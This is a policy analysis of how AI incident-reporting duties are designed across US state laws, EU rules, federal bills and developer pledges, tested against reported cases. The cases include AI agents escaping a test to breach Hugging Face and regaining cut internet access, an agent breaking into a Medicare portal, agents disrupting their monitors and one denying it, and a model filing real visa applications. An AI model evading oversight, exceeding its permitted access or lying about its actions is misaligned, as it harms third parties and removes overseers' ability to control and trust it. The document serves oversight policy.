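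Three of the four kinds of incident can be ruled out quickly because the breach did not cause enough harm:

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | The agents broke into a company that hosts AI models | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk that materializes | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
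| Loss of control | The agents got internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them | Death or bodily injury |

In the second row, the law specifically mentions what occurred, an autonomous cyberattack, but requires a report only once the damage is enormous. Arnold and Llerena observe that by then the government and the public would usually know about the attack anyway.

The fourth kind, deception, requires no injury. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, all of which must be present.

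**Deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report strengthened the case that the agents subverted controls by showing that they had gained administrator rights over a shared server and regained internet access after OpenAI cut it off. The report gave less evidence of deception, because an agent can break through a barrier without misleading anyone, and OpenAI's staff had been able to see the agents' message board.

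**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This element is probably met. The breach occurred during a test, but the test was designed to measure whether models could exploit software in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. A developer could argue the opposite, since the test deliberately encouraged hacking.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the breach fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. It did show that the models could carry out a cyberattack on their own, but most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and the law cannot sensibly treat them all as incidents. A state could reply that agents capable of attacking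 a well-defended company without instructions have shown an ability that could cause a catastrophe elsewhere. That argument seems at least respectable, particularly since OpenAI thought the research model dangerous enough to stop using it altogether, though a company's lawyers would also have a respectable answer.

OpenAI would have had to report only if all three elements were present, and each is open to dispute. The developer first judges whether they are present, using evidence that the state does not have. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but the law requires a report only if the developer has already concluded that one of these is true.

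If the breach did qualify, California's deadline would have been August 4, 15 days after OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach. New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours, would have required a report by July 23. OpenAI announced its role publicly on July 21, and the announcement contained more than the brief description that the states require. So even under a clear duty to report, officials would have learned little that they could not read in the news. The duty would have mattered more for an incident that the company had not chosen to publish.

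The answer is different under the European rules, where the breach plausibly counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The unreleased research model may have been outside the AI Act, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, was also involved. If that was enough to bring the breach under the Act, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office by July 25. It is unclear whether it did. The Commission could not have punished a failure to report at the time, because its enforcement powers did not begin until the following week.

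The deception category fits the two cases of weakened monitoring from October better than it fits the Hugging Face breach. During ordinary coding work, OpenAI's agents disrupted the systems that monitored them, and one later denied it. That could satisfy the first two elements, but only if the agents used deception to weaken the monitoring and did not merely lie about it afterwards. Even then, OpenAI would have to report the behaviour only if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not rate either case among its most severe, so it could easily have decided it had nothing to report.

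### Which governments are left out

In the United States, a state government usually receives a report first, but the federal government has most of the expertise and legal authority for a national security emergency. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General may forward an incident report to the federal government, the governor, the legislature or another state agency, but they don't have to. The law sets no deadline and names no federal recipient, and they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sending anything. Illinois has nearly the same rule. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office within a single national government, and a report to California or Illinois would also have to pass from the state to the federal government.

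California and Illinois have stricter rules for summaries of risk from internal use, which are the documents most likely to describe a danger before it causes harm. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and they are not on the list of documents that officials may forward. Arnold and Llerena find this puzzling, because information about unreleased models is probably what national security officials most need. New York lets its office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at the office's discretion.

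An official who has not received a report is also unlikely to learn that it exists. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, with good reason, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. The states will publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined figures. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

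The federal government could one day receive reports directly. Each state can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly equal to its own, and developers could then comply by following the federal standard. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time. California and Illinois would not, so federal officials could receive reports that those two states do not, the reverse of the current gap.

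Foreign governments are in a worse position. The California and Illinois laws do not list them as permitted recipients. New York's broader phrase might include them, and the 24-hour report could perhaps go to a foreign police force with jurisdiction over the incident, but the laws make neither point clear. None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to warn the country where the harm occurred. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it had counted, OpenAI could have met its main duty by reporting it to an office in California.

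The European rules could have the same result. Suppose the agent in the Medicare case ran on a model that OpenAI sold in Europe, and that the breach was serious enough for the five-day deadline to apply. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, so it would have had to report it to the AI Office by August 17, more than three weeks before Australia heard about it. Australia would then have depended on officials in Brussels to pass on the warning.

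The EU AI Act's *Article 78* governs whether authorities could share a developer's confidential information with governments outside the Union. Paragraph 1 requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Paragraph 5 allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union, and only where the exchange is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement with that country guarantees adequate protection. Such an arrangement takes time to negotiate, so it would have to exist before the emergency. Paragraph 4 may offer a faster route, because it preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to issue warnings, including across borders. A warning that a government portal had a weakness might not need to reveal any of the developer's secrets.

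Arnold and Llerena see paragraph 5 mainly as an opportunity for the United States. American companies may soon be giving the AI Office information that federal officials lack, and an agreement with the EU would let those officials see some of it. But the paragraph refers to "regulatory authorities", and the United States has no federal regulator specifically for frontier AI, so the two sides would have to decide which American body qualified.

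### What developers have promised

Voluntary promises could fill some of these gaps, but developers have made few of them. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute looked for public commitments to notify governments and for company procedures on reporting serious incidents. It found no published incident-reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the five had made some commitment to notify a government about a dangerous model:

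| Company | Commitment as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protection than its ASL-2 safety standard |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim to share" information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety |
| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |

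Both commitments depend on a model's capabilities rather than its actions. Under its commitment, Anthropic would tell the government that a more dangerous kind of model existed, which is useful background for a later emergency, but it would not have to report that such a model had broken into somebody's network. Google DeepMind's commitment is closer to an emergency warning, but the company decides whether the risk is unmitigated and material, and it promises only to "aim" to share information. Neither commitment sets a deadline.

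The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more extensive preparations. It told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at relevant government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber risks. It also said that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this on both internal and public systems. These are the company's own survey answers, so they don't show how it would behave in an emergency.

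Developers have promised more to one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found few details of how this sharing works. If it works well, a rival company could learn of a danger before any government does.

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and some of these commitments may have changed since 2025. OpenAI, for example, introduced its framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour in September 2026, after the two breaches. Publishing cases informs both governments and the public, but sometimes only months after the event.

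California law can make some of these promises enforceable. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. A promise in a framework to tell the government within 24 hours would therefore become a legal duty. That promise could cover many more events than the state's definition of a critical safety incident. But a developer could also avoid the risk of a fine by leaving the promise out, or by promising only to "aim" to notify.

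## How should an emergency notification duty be designed?

A law could replace such promises with a firm duty to warn the government. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced three bills with such a duty in the summer of 2026: the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bills differ on which events start the duty, how long the developer has to give notice, who receives the notice and how much it must contain. Ortega proposes another version.

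| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of human control, theft of model weights, dangerous new capabilities, some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incident, which usually need not involve harm | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for the 24-hour report |
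| AI Kill Switch Act | Resistance to shutdown, concealment, loss of control or large-scale harm, all outside testing | 15 days from awareness | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | 24 hours from discovery | A government agency |

None of these is law, and the details may change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that its co-sponsor Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The SAFE AI Act announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs gives no trigger or deadline for incident reports, and the sponsors were still asking for comments. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and would have to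 be reintroduced.

### The trigger

Harm is the easiest trigger to recognise, but it is the least useful one for deciding on a halt. Under the state laws, a developer that loses control of a model usually does not have to report it until somebody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act uses the state definition of a critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for theft of model weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident do not require harm. If a model had escaped and seemed likely to kill somebody within days, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police.

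Loss of control is harder to define than harm, and the FRONTIER Act does not define it. The AI Kill Switch Act defines it as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or subverting a monitor. That definition might not cover the Medicare breach. The agent's job was to research medical spending, and it broke into the portal to get data on that spending. OpenAI could have argued that it intended the goal, just not the method.

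Three federal agencies have since written a definition that avoids this problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the rules, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies whatever the agent's goal, and whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. It excludes cases in which an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker has fed it instructions.

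A case Anthropic disclosed the same month shows how mild such an incident can be. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, though no trigger based on harm would catch it.

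Drafters must also decide how sure the developer has to be before the clock starts. The Kill Switch Act's clock starts when the company "becomes aware" of an incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act's starts when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The FRONTIER Act uses the same test as Illinois, so its clock may start earlier, when staff have the facts but haven't yet concluded that an incident occurred. The table gives the latest reporting date for the Hugging Face breach for each event that could start the clock.

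| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team notices forbidden internet access, about May 26 | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| Staff investigate a security alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| Responders find an unauthorised administrator account, July 4 | July 7 | July 11 | July 19 |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the breach, July 20 | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

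The break-in began on July 11. The choice of starting event moves the deadline by almost eight weeks, while the choice between 72 hours and 15 days moves it by only 12 days. Congress could therefore gain more by choosing an earlier starting event than by shortening the reporting period. But the early dates assume that the May and June events met the legal definition. The company would have judged that first, and its staff had not thought the events serious.

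Nuclear regulation deals with this problem by setting a deadline for deciding whether there is an emergency. Once instruments show that conditions have crossed an emergency threshold, a US plant operator has 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare an emergency. The reporting clock starts at the declaration, so the operator cannot delay the report by continuing to study the problem. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alarm is a step toward a similar rule, and a law could start the reporting clock when that limit expires. Under such a law, the duty to report would have begun on June 27, when the staff on call found that the activity was real, whatever they thought it meant.

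#### Near misses and new capabilities

The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers some near misses, meaning events that were likely to cause a serious incident but did not. A developer must report one only if luck or somebody else's action, rather than its own safeguards, prevented the incident. This limit spares officials reports of routine successes, but it also hides how often only a developer's last safeguard prevented an incident. If an agent got past four barriers before a fifth stopped it, officials would probably want to know that the first four had failed. As Hoefer describes it, the federal guidance has no such limit and counts any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident as a near miss. Ortega adds that incident rules in other dangerous industries include near misses.

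A new capability can give the earliest warning, because it may appear before a model has done anything wrong. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. It would require developers to report capabilities that could materially help with attacks on important software or infrastructure, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also require them to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up AI research. The word "unprompted" may exclude the most common case, in which engineers ask a model to do research and it does the work well.

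Capabilities seldom emerge on a particular day. Test scores rise from one saved version of a model to the next, and somebody has to decide which score means that the model "could materially enable" an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement or even weapons-related capabilities. A capability also rarely requires a halt within hours. It would make sense to give capability reports a deadline of about a week and reserve the shortest deadline for a system that is misbehaving now.

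Ortega would have each developer define in advance what triggers a notification. Before releasing a model, the company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled user without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit weaknesses in realistic software. If such a user later did so with the model's help, the company would have to report it even if nobody had been attacked.

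This gives staff something concrete to check an event against, and it catches danger before it causes harm. But the company writes the claims, so a company that claimed little would have little to report. The government would need to approve each case to prevent that. The phrase "any event which weakens a claim" also has no lower limit, so a mildly worrying test result might count. The scheme also leaves out unreleased models, such as the research model in the Hugging Face breach, though Ortega notes that developers could write cases for them too.

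### Incidents during tests

Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and officials would learn little from a report of every instance. All three bills therefore exclude some test behaviour from the reporting duty. How they define that exclusion matters a great deal, because the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. ExploitGym was a structured test. One could argue that the breach is still covered, because the environment stopped being controlled when the agents left it and Hugging Face's 41 servers were never part of the test. OpenAI could answer that only red-teaming needs a controlled environment, since the bill does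 not define "other structured testing". Both readings are plausible, so the bill might not cover the best-known incident of its kind.

The drafters had probably never heard of the escape when they wrote the bill, which would explain the problem. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, but the printed text is dated July 13, the last day of the break-in and eight days before OpenAI announced its role. The drafters could fix the problem by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

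The other two bills have narrower exclusions. In the FRONTIER Act, only the deception category has one, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so loss of control during a test would count. This fits the sponsors' intentions, as a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a system that broke out of its developer's testing environment as exactly the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes attempts to evade control only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour is the sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in such use. This exclusion would not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym measured hacking skill rather than willingness to escape, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale.

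The next table applies the three texts to four incidents, assuming each bill had been in force and covered the model. No court or agency has interpreted any of the texts.

| Incident | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably covered, as unauthorised access | Probably, as loss of control | Disputable, because of the testing exclusion |
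| Medicare portal breach | Probably, as unauthorised access | Possibly, as loss of control | Doubtful, because the goal was intended |
| OpenAI agents weaken their monitors | Probably, as circumventing safeguards | Possibly, as loss of control or deception | Probably, as subverting a monitor |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | Possibly | Doubtful | Probably not, because it was a test |

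The AI Incident Reporting Act has the widest trigger but the second-longest ordinary deadline, after the Kill Switch Act. In most of these incidents, the government would have learned more from a wide trigger with a week's delay than from a narrow trigger with a fast deadline.

### The length of the clock

The password-copying agent from the invented case in the first section gives a rough idea of what each deadline is worth. Staff notice the agent after four days, officials take two days to decide, and the shutdown takes six hours. If the company uses all the time it has and waits for an order, the agent runs for the following periods:

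| Reporting deadline | Time until the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 21 days 6 hours |
| 7 days | 13 days 6 hours |
| 72 hours | 9 days 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 7 days 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 days 7 hours |

Cutting the notification deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, while cutting it from 24 hours to one hour saves only 23 hours and is worthwhile only if someone is ready to act on the notice that day.

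The 15-day deadline is especially odd in the AI Kill Switch Act, whose main purpose is to let the government stop a dangerous system. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, and the developer's report may be the only evidence of one. In the Hugging Face case, a report on August 4 would have arrived ten days after OpenAI had itself stopped the research model. The Secretary could also learn of an incident from a victim or the news and then issue subpoenas, but neither source would help with an internal system whose victims had noticed nothing. The drafters may have taken the 15 days from California's law, where speed matters less because the recipient of the report has no power to stop anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act also allowed 15 days, which its sponsors cut to 72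 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require "expedited reporting" of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill would have no definite deadline for these reports until the Secretary of Commerce set the number of hours.

Older industries have shorter or more graduated deadlines:

| Industry in the United States | First notice | What starts the clock | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
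| Nuclear power | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Declaration of an emergency, or another listed event | In writing within 60 days, for many events |
| Aviation | Immediately | An accident or listed serious incident | Within 10 days of an accident |
| Banking | 36 hours | The bank determines that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to | None under this rule |
| Critical infrastructure, cyber incidents | 72 hours, once the rule takes effect | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | Updates as facts emerge |
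| Medical devices | 5 working days or 30 days | Information that a device may have caused death or serious injury, or would be likely to if it malfunctioned again | Updates as facts emerge |

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.72, sets deadlines by urgency. A plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour that it has declared an emergency, within four hours about events such as a shutdown that its operating rules require, and within eight hours about a seriously degraded safety barrier or a fault that could have disabled a safety system, even if it did not. President Trump ordered the commission in 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale, so the hours may change, but setting deadlines by urgency would suit AI well. Europe's AI rules instead set deadlines by the kind of harm. That may suit an investigation, but an official considering a halt mainly needs to know whether the danger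 is continuing.

Vague triggers can delay a notification duty, as has happened with cyber incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, set a 72-hour deadline but left CISA to define which incidents companies must report. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the definition was still unsettled after four years. The deadline does not bind anyone until the final rule takes effect. The AI bills also leave a lot to later regulations. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to decide which models it covers.

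A reporting deadline does not shorten the time a developer takes to discover an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. A 24-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by some days. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require better monitoring or regular searches of developers' old logs, as OpenAI did voluntarily after July.

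### The recipient

The recipient of an emergency notice should be able to act on it, or at least be in constant contact with someone who can. The AI Kill Switch Act meets this requirement best because the department that receives the report can also order the shutdown. The AI Incident Reporting Act creates no new power to halt a model, but the Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, used export controls to force a shutdown in June.

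The FRONTIER Act sends ordinary reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and the most urgent ones to the police. Police officers can rescue people and arrest suspects, but few forces could judge whether an AI model needs to be shut down. The Under Secretary may not even receive reports of urgent incidents, because the 72-hour reporting duty applies "except as provided in" the paragraph about the police. A company could argue that it has to report an urgent incident only to the police. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a sentence requiring both reports would remove the ambiguity.

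Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce must notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. Although Congress can't pass a law in time to stop a runaway agent, its members can ask the department what it is doing, which makes it harder for a report to go unread. But notifying them also means that more people hear about a weakness that may still be open to attack.

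Developers have no comparable single place to call today. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The NIST guidance separately sets up channels to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. A company might therefore have to notify several federal bodies as well as California's Office of Emergency Services. A single form that reached all of them would save time, particularly if the SAFE AI Act became law, because the Act would let states keep stronger rules.

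Someone has to be on duty at all hours to receive the notice. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for almost 36 hours, longer than the period Ortega would allow for notice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffs an operations centre day and night and can ask a plant to keep a line open during an event. The AI Incident Reporting Act calls for a secure way to submit reports and the FRONTIER Act for a confidential one, but none of the three bills requires anyone to be on duty.

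The bills also don't require developers to notify the victim of an incident. Banking offers a model. A company that provides computing services to banks must warn affected banks of a serious disruption as soon as possible. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia directly, rather than rely on an American agency to forward the news. Ortega suggests that customers and companies that build on a model may also need a way to report incidents themselves. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public do this.

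### False alarms

A broad trigger produces more false alarms, and because real emergencies are rare, even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer's monitoring software flags 10,000 events in a year, of which 10 are real dangers, and the legal trigger catches 90 percent of the real dangers and 2 percent of the other events. The government then receives 9 notices of real dangers and about 200 false alarms, and one real danger goes unreported.

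The share of notices that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of flagged events that are real, *s* the share of real events that the trigger catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it catches by mistake. Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02, which gives about 4 percent. The result depends heavily on *p*: if 100 of the 10,000 events were real, the same trigger would give notices that were real nearly a third of the time.

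A stricter trigger produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the real dangers. These figures are also invented:

| Trigger | Real dangers reported | False notices | Real dangers missed | Share of notices that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50% of real events, 0.1% of others | 5 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Medium: 90% and 2% | 9 | 200 | 1 | 4% |
| Loose: 100% and 10% | 10 | 999 | 0 | 1% |

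Whether 209 notices a year are too many depends on how much work each one takes. They come to about four a week, and if an official spends an hour on each, the year's notices would take about five weeks of one person's time. The medium trigger produces about 22 false notices for each real one, so it is worthwhile if an early warning of a real danger is worth more than 22 wasted hours, which it surely is. The answer would change if each notice required a developer's engineers to leave the emergency for two days to write a long report. It would also change with the number of events. OpenAI searched through billions of runs after July, and a trigger that worked for 10,000 flagged events might produce more notices than an agency could handle at that scale.

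False alarms take up working hours, and people who receive 22 of them for every real one also learn to expect that the next will be false. An agency could limit this effect by sorting notices by severity and immediately telephoning the developer about the most severe.

A false halt does much more harm than a false notice. If the medium trigger stopped systems automatically, it would stop about 200 harmless ones a year, and hospitals or power companies might depend on some of them. A law can therefore set a low bar for notifying the government and a higher one for ordering a halt. The Kill Switch Act uses one definition for both, so widening that definition to improve reporting would also widen the power to shut systems down.

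### A short notice first, a full report later

The law can reduce the burdens of both fast reporting and false alarms by splitting the report in two. The developer would send a few lines as soon as the trigger is met, then investigate and either send a full report or withdraw the notice. Nuclear plants already telephone first, follow up in writing for many events, and can retract a notification if the event turns out not to qualify. The bank rule goes further and doesn't prescribe what the first notice must contain, so a bank can meet its deadline with a phone call.

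In the example above, officials would get 209 short notices. Suppose the developer's staff can clear 95 percent of the false alarms within three days without dismissing any real dangers. They would withdraw 190 notices and write 19 full reports, 9 of them on real dangers. The agency would know about all 9 from the beginning and would have to read only the 19 full reports.

Developers will sometimes withdraw a notice wrongly. The OpenAI staff who looked into the June 27 alert and let the run continue would probably have withdrawn theirs. A withdrawal should therefore state a reason, and officials could check a random sample, as well as any case in which the same kind of alarm keeps returning. Over a few years, the government would also learn from the withdrawals how often each kind of alarm turns out to be real, which it does not know now, and could use those figures to adjust the trigger.

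The short notice should contain what somebody needs to decide on a halt:

- which system is involved, and whether it is still running
- what it did, and when staff noticed
- what the developer has already stopped
- who outside the company may be in danger
- the telephone number of a person who can shut the system down

The FRONTIER Act instead requires the date, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it counts as a critical safety incident. Requiring that explanation could delay the warning because the company's lawyers would have to settle a legal question first. The Under Secretary could add to the list by regulation but would do better to move the legal explanation to the later report.

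The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the two-stage design. A company must submit an initial report within seven days, or sooner if the Secretary demands it. The report need include only what the company knows at the time, but the company must send further reports as it learns more, and these must cover the steps it is taking to reduce the danger. However, the bill requires "a detailed description of the activity" within the seven days, which a cautious company might take as a reason to finish its investigation before reporting. The Secretary could prevent that by setting a separate deadline of a few hours for the short notice. The bill also limits the use of reports against the company that submits them, which may make it less risky for a company to be candid.

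The full report can then cover what the developer has no time to establish before the first notice. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes calls for developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that can't be altered undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before the system runs again. Such an investigation can reasonably take weeks. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Under a two-stage rule, it could have sent a five-line notice in August and taken just as long to complete the full report.

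Early notices will often contain errors. OpenAI first called the stronger model in the Hugging Face breach a "pre-release" model and corrected this a week later. If the law punished every error, companies would wait to report until they were certain. The law could instead require prompt corrections and penalize only statements that the company knew to be false. Officials would have to respond to the first notice by calling the developer and preparing for a halt, and order one on the basis of that notice alone only in the clearest cases.

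## Why might a developer stay silent, and what would change that?

A notification duty works only if the developer obeys it, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has. A company that finds something dangerous in its logs has to weigh the consequences of reporting it against the chance that somebody finds out anyway.

### What a report can cost

The halt itself may be the main reason a developer stays silent. An official who hears of a danger may order the company to stop selling its best model or abandon a training run, while the company still has to pay for staff and computers. Customers may move to a rival and not come back. People harmed by the model may use the report in a lawsuit. A useful report also has to explain how the model got past its safeguards, which would help an attacker, and what the model can do, which would interest competitors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls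 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in one federal bill.

An open company may also look worse than a secretive one. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

Reporting has benefits too. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Message Incoming* that it builds public trust, wins favour with enforcement agencies and makes the whole industry safer. But the company that reports bears nearly all the burden and shares the gain in safety with its competitors.

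### What officials can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that silence reveals bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If a box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to give the exact number.

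CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises Milgrom's argument as a chain of disclosures. The firm with the best news announces it. Any firm still silent must then have worse news, so the firm with the second-best news announces its own, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

If this argument held for AI, an official could treat silence about a safety test as a sign of a terrible result, and developers would publish their results to avoid the suspicion. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free, that others can check it, and that officials know the developer has information to disclose. The last assumption is the weakest for AI incidents. An official who has heard nothing from a developer for a month can't tell whether it is hiding an incident or had none to report.

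*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not help a competitor. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

A simple version of the model shows how much this lets a developer hide. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and officials think there is a chance *q* that the developer has run it. They judge a silent developer by the average of everyone who would be silent, which includes developers that never ran the test and those hiding a low score. A developer that has a score will hide it if it is below

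100 × (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

| Chance that the developer has a score | Scores it hides |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

Even when officials are 90 percent sure that a result exists, the developer can hide the worst results, nearly a quarter of the total, and these are the ones that matter for a halt. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a later model in which a firm hides less as investors become more likely to learn whether it has any information.

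An official learns even less from silence about incidents, because most months have none. If a serious incident happens in one month out of 20 and the developer hides them all, an official who hears nothing in a given month should put the chance of a hidden incident at only 5 percent. Few officials would order a halt at those odds.

A law could make silence more informative by requiring developers to sign a statement each month that they know of no reportable incident. A developer that knew of one would then have to disclose it or lie in writing. The requirement would also make missing information easier to notice, which matters because consumers in experiments assumed the worst about missing information only when it was very obvious that a seller had left it out and they could compare several products side by side.

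### How large a penalty would have to be

A developer that cares only about money will report when

*p* × *F* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that somebody finds out, *F* is what the company would then lose by having stayed silent, and *C* is the cost of reporting. If *p* is 30 percent and *C* is $200 million, *F* must exceed about $667 million.

Discovery would probably bring the same halt and lawsuits as a report, which would cost the developer about $200 million of the $667 million even without a fine. The fine would then have to exceed about $467 million. If discovery came too late for a halt to be useful, the fine would have to be closer to the full $667 million.

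The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $2 million and count each day of a continuing violation separately. The table compares it with the other two House bills, relying on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Maximum for failing to report | Days needed to reach $667 million | Maximum for disobeying an emergency order |
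|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million a day | 334 | Creates no such orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | 334 | $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million a day | 667 | $10 million a day |

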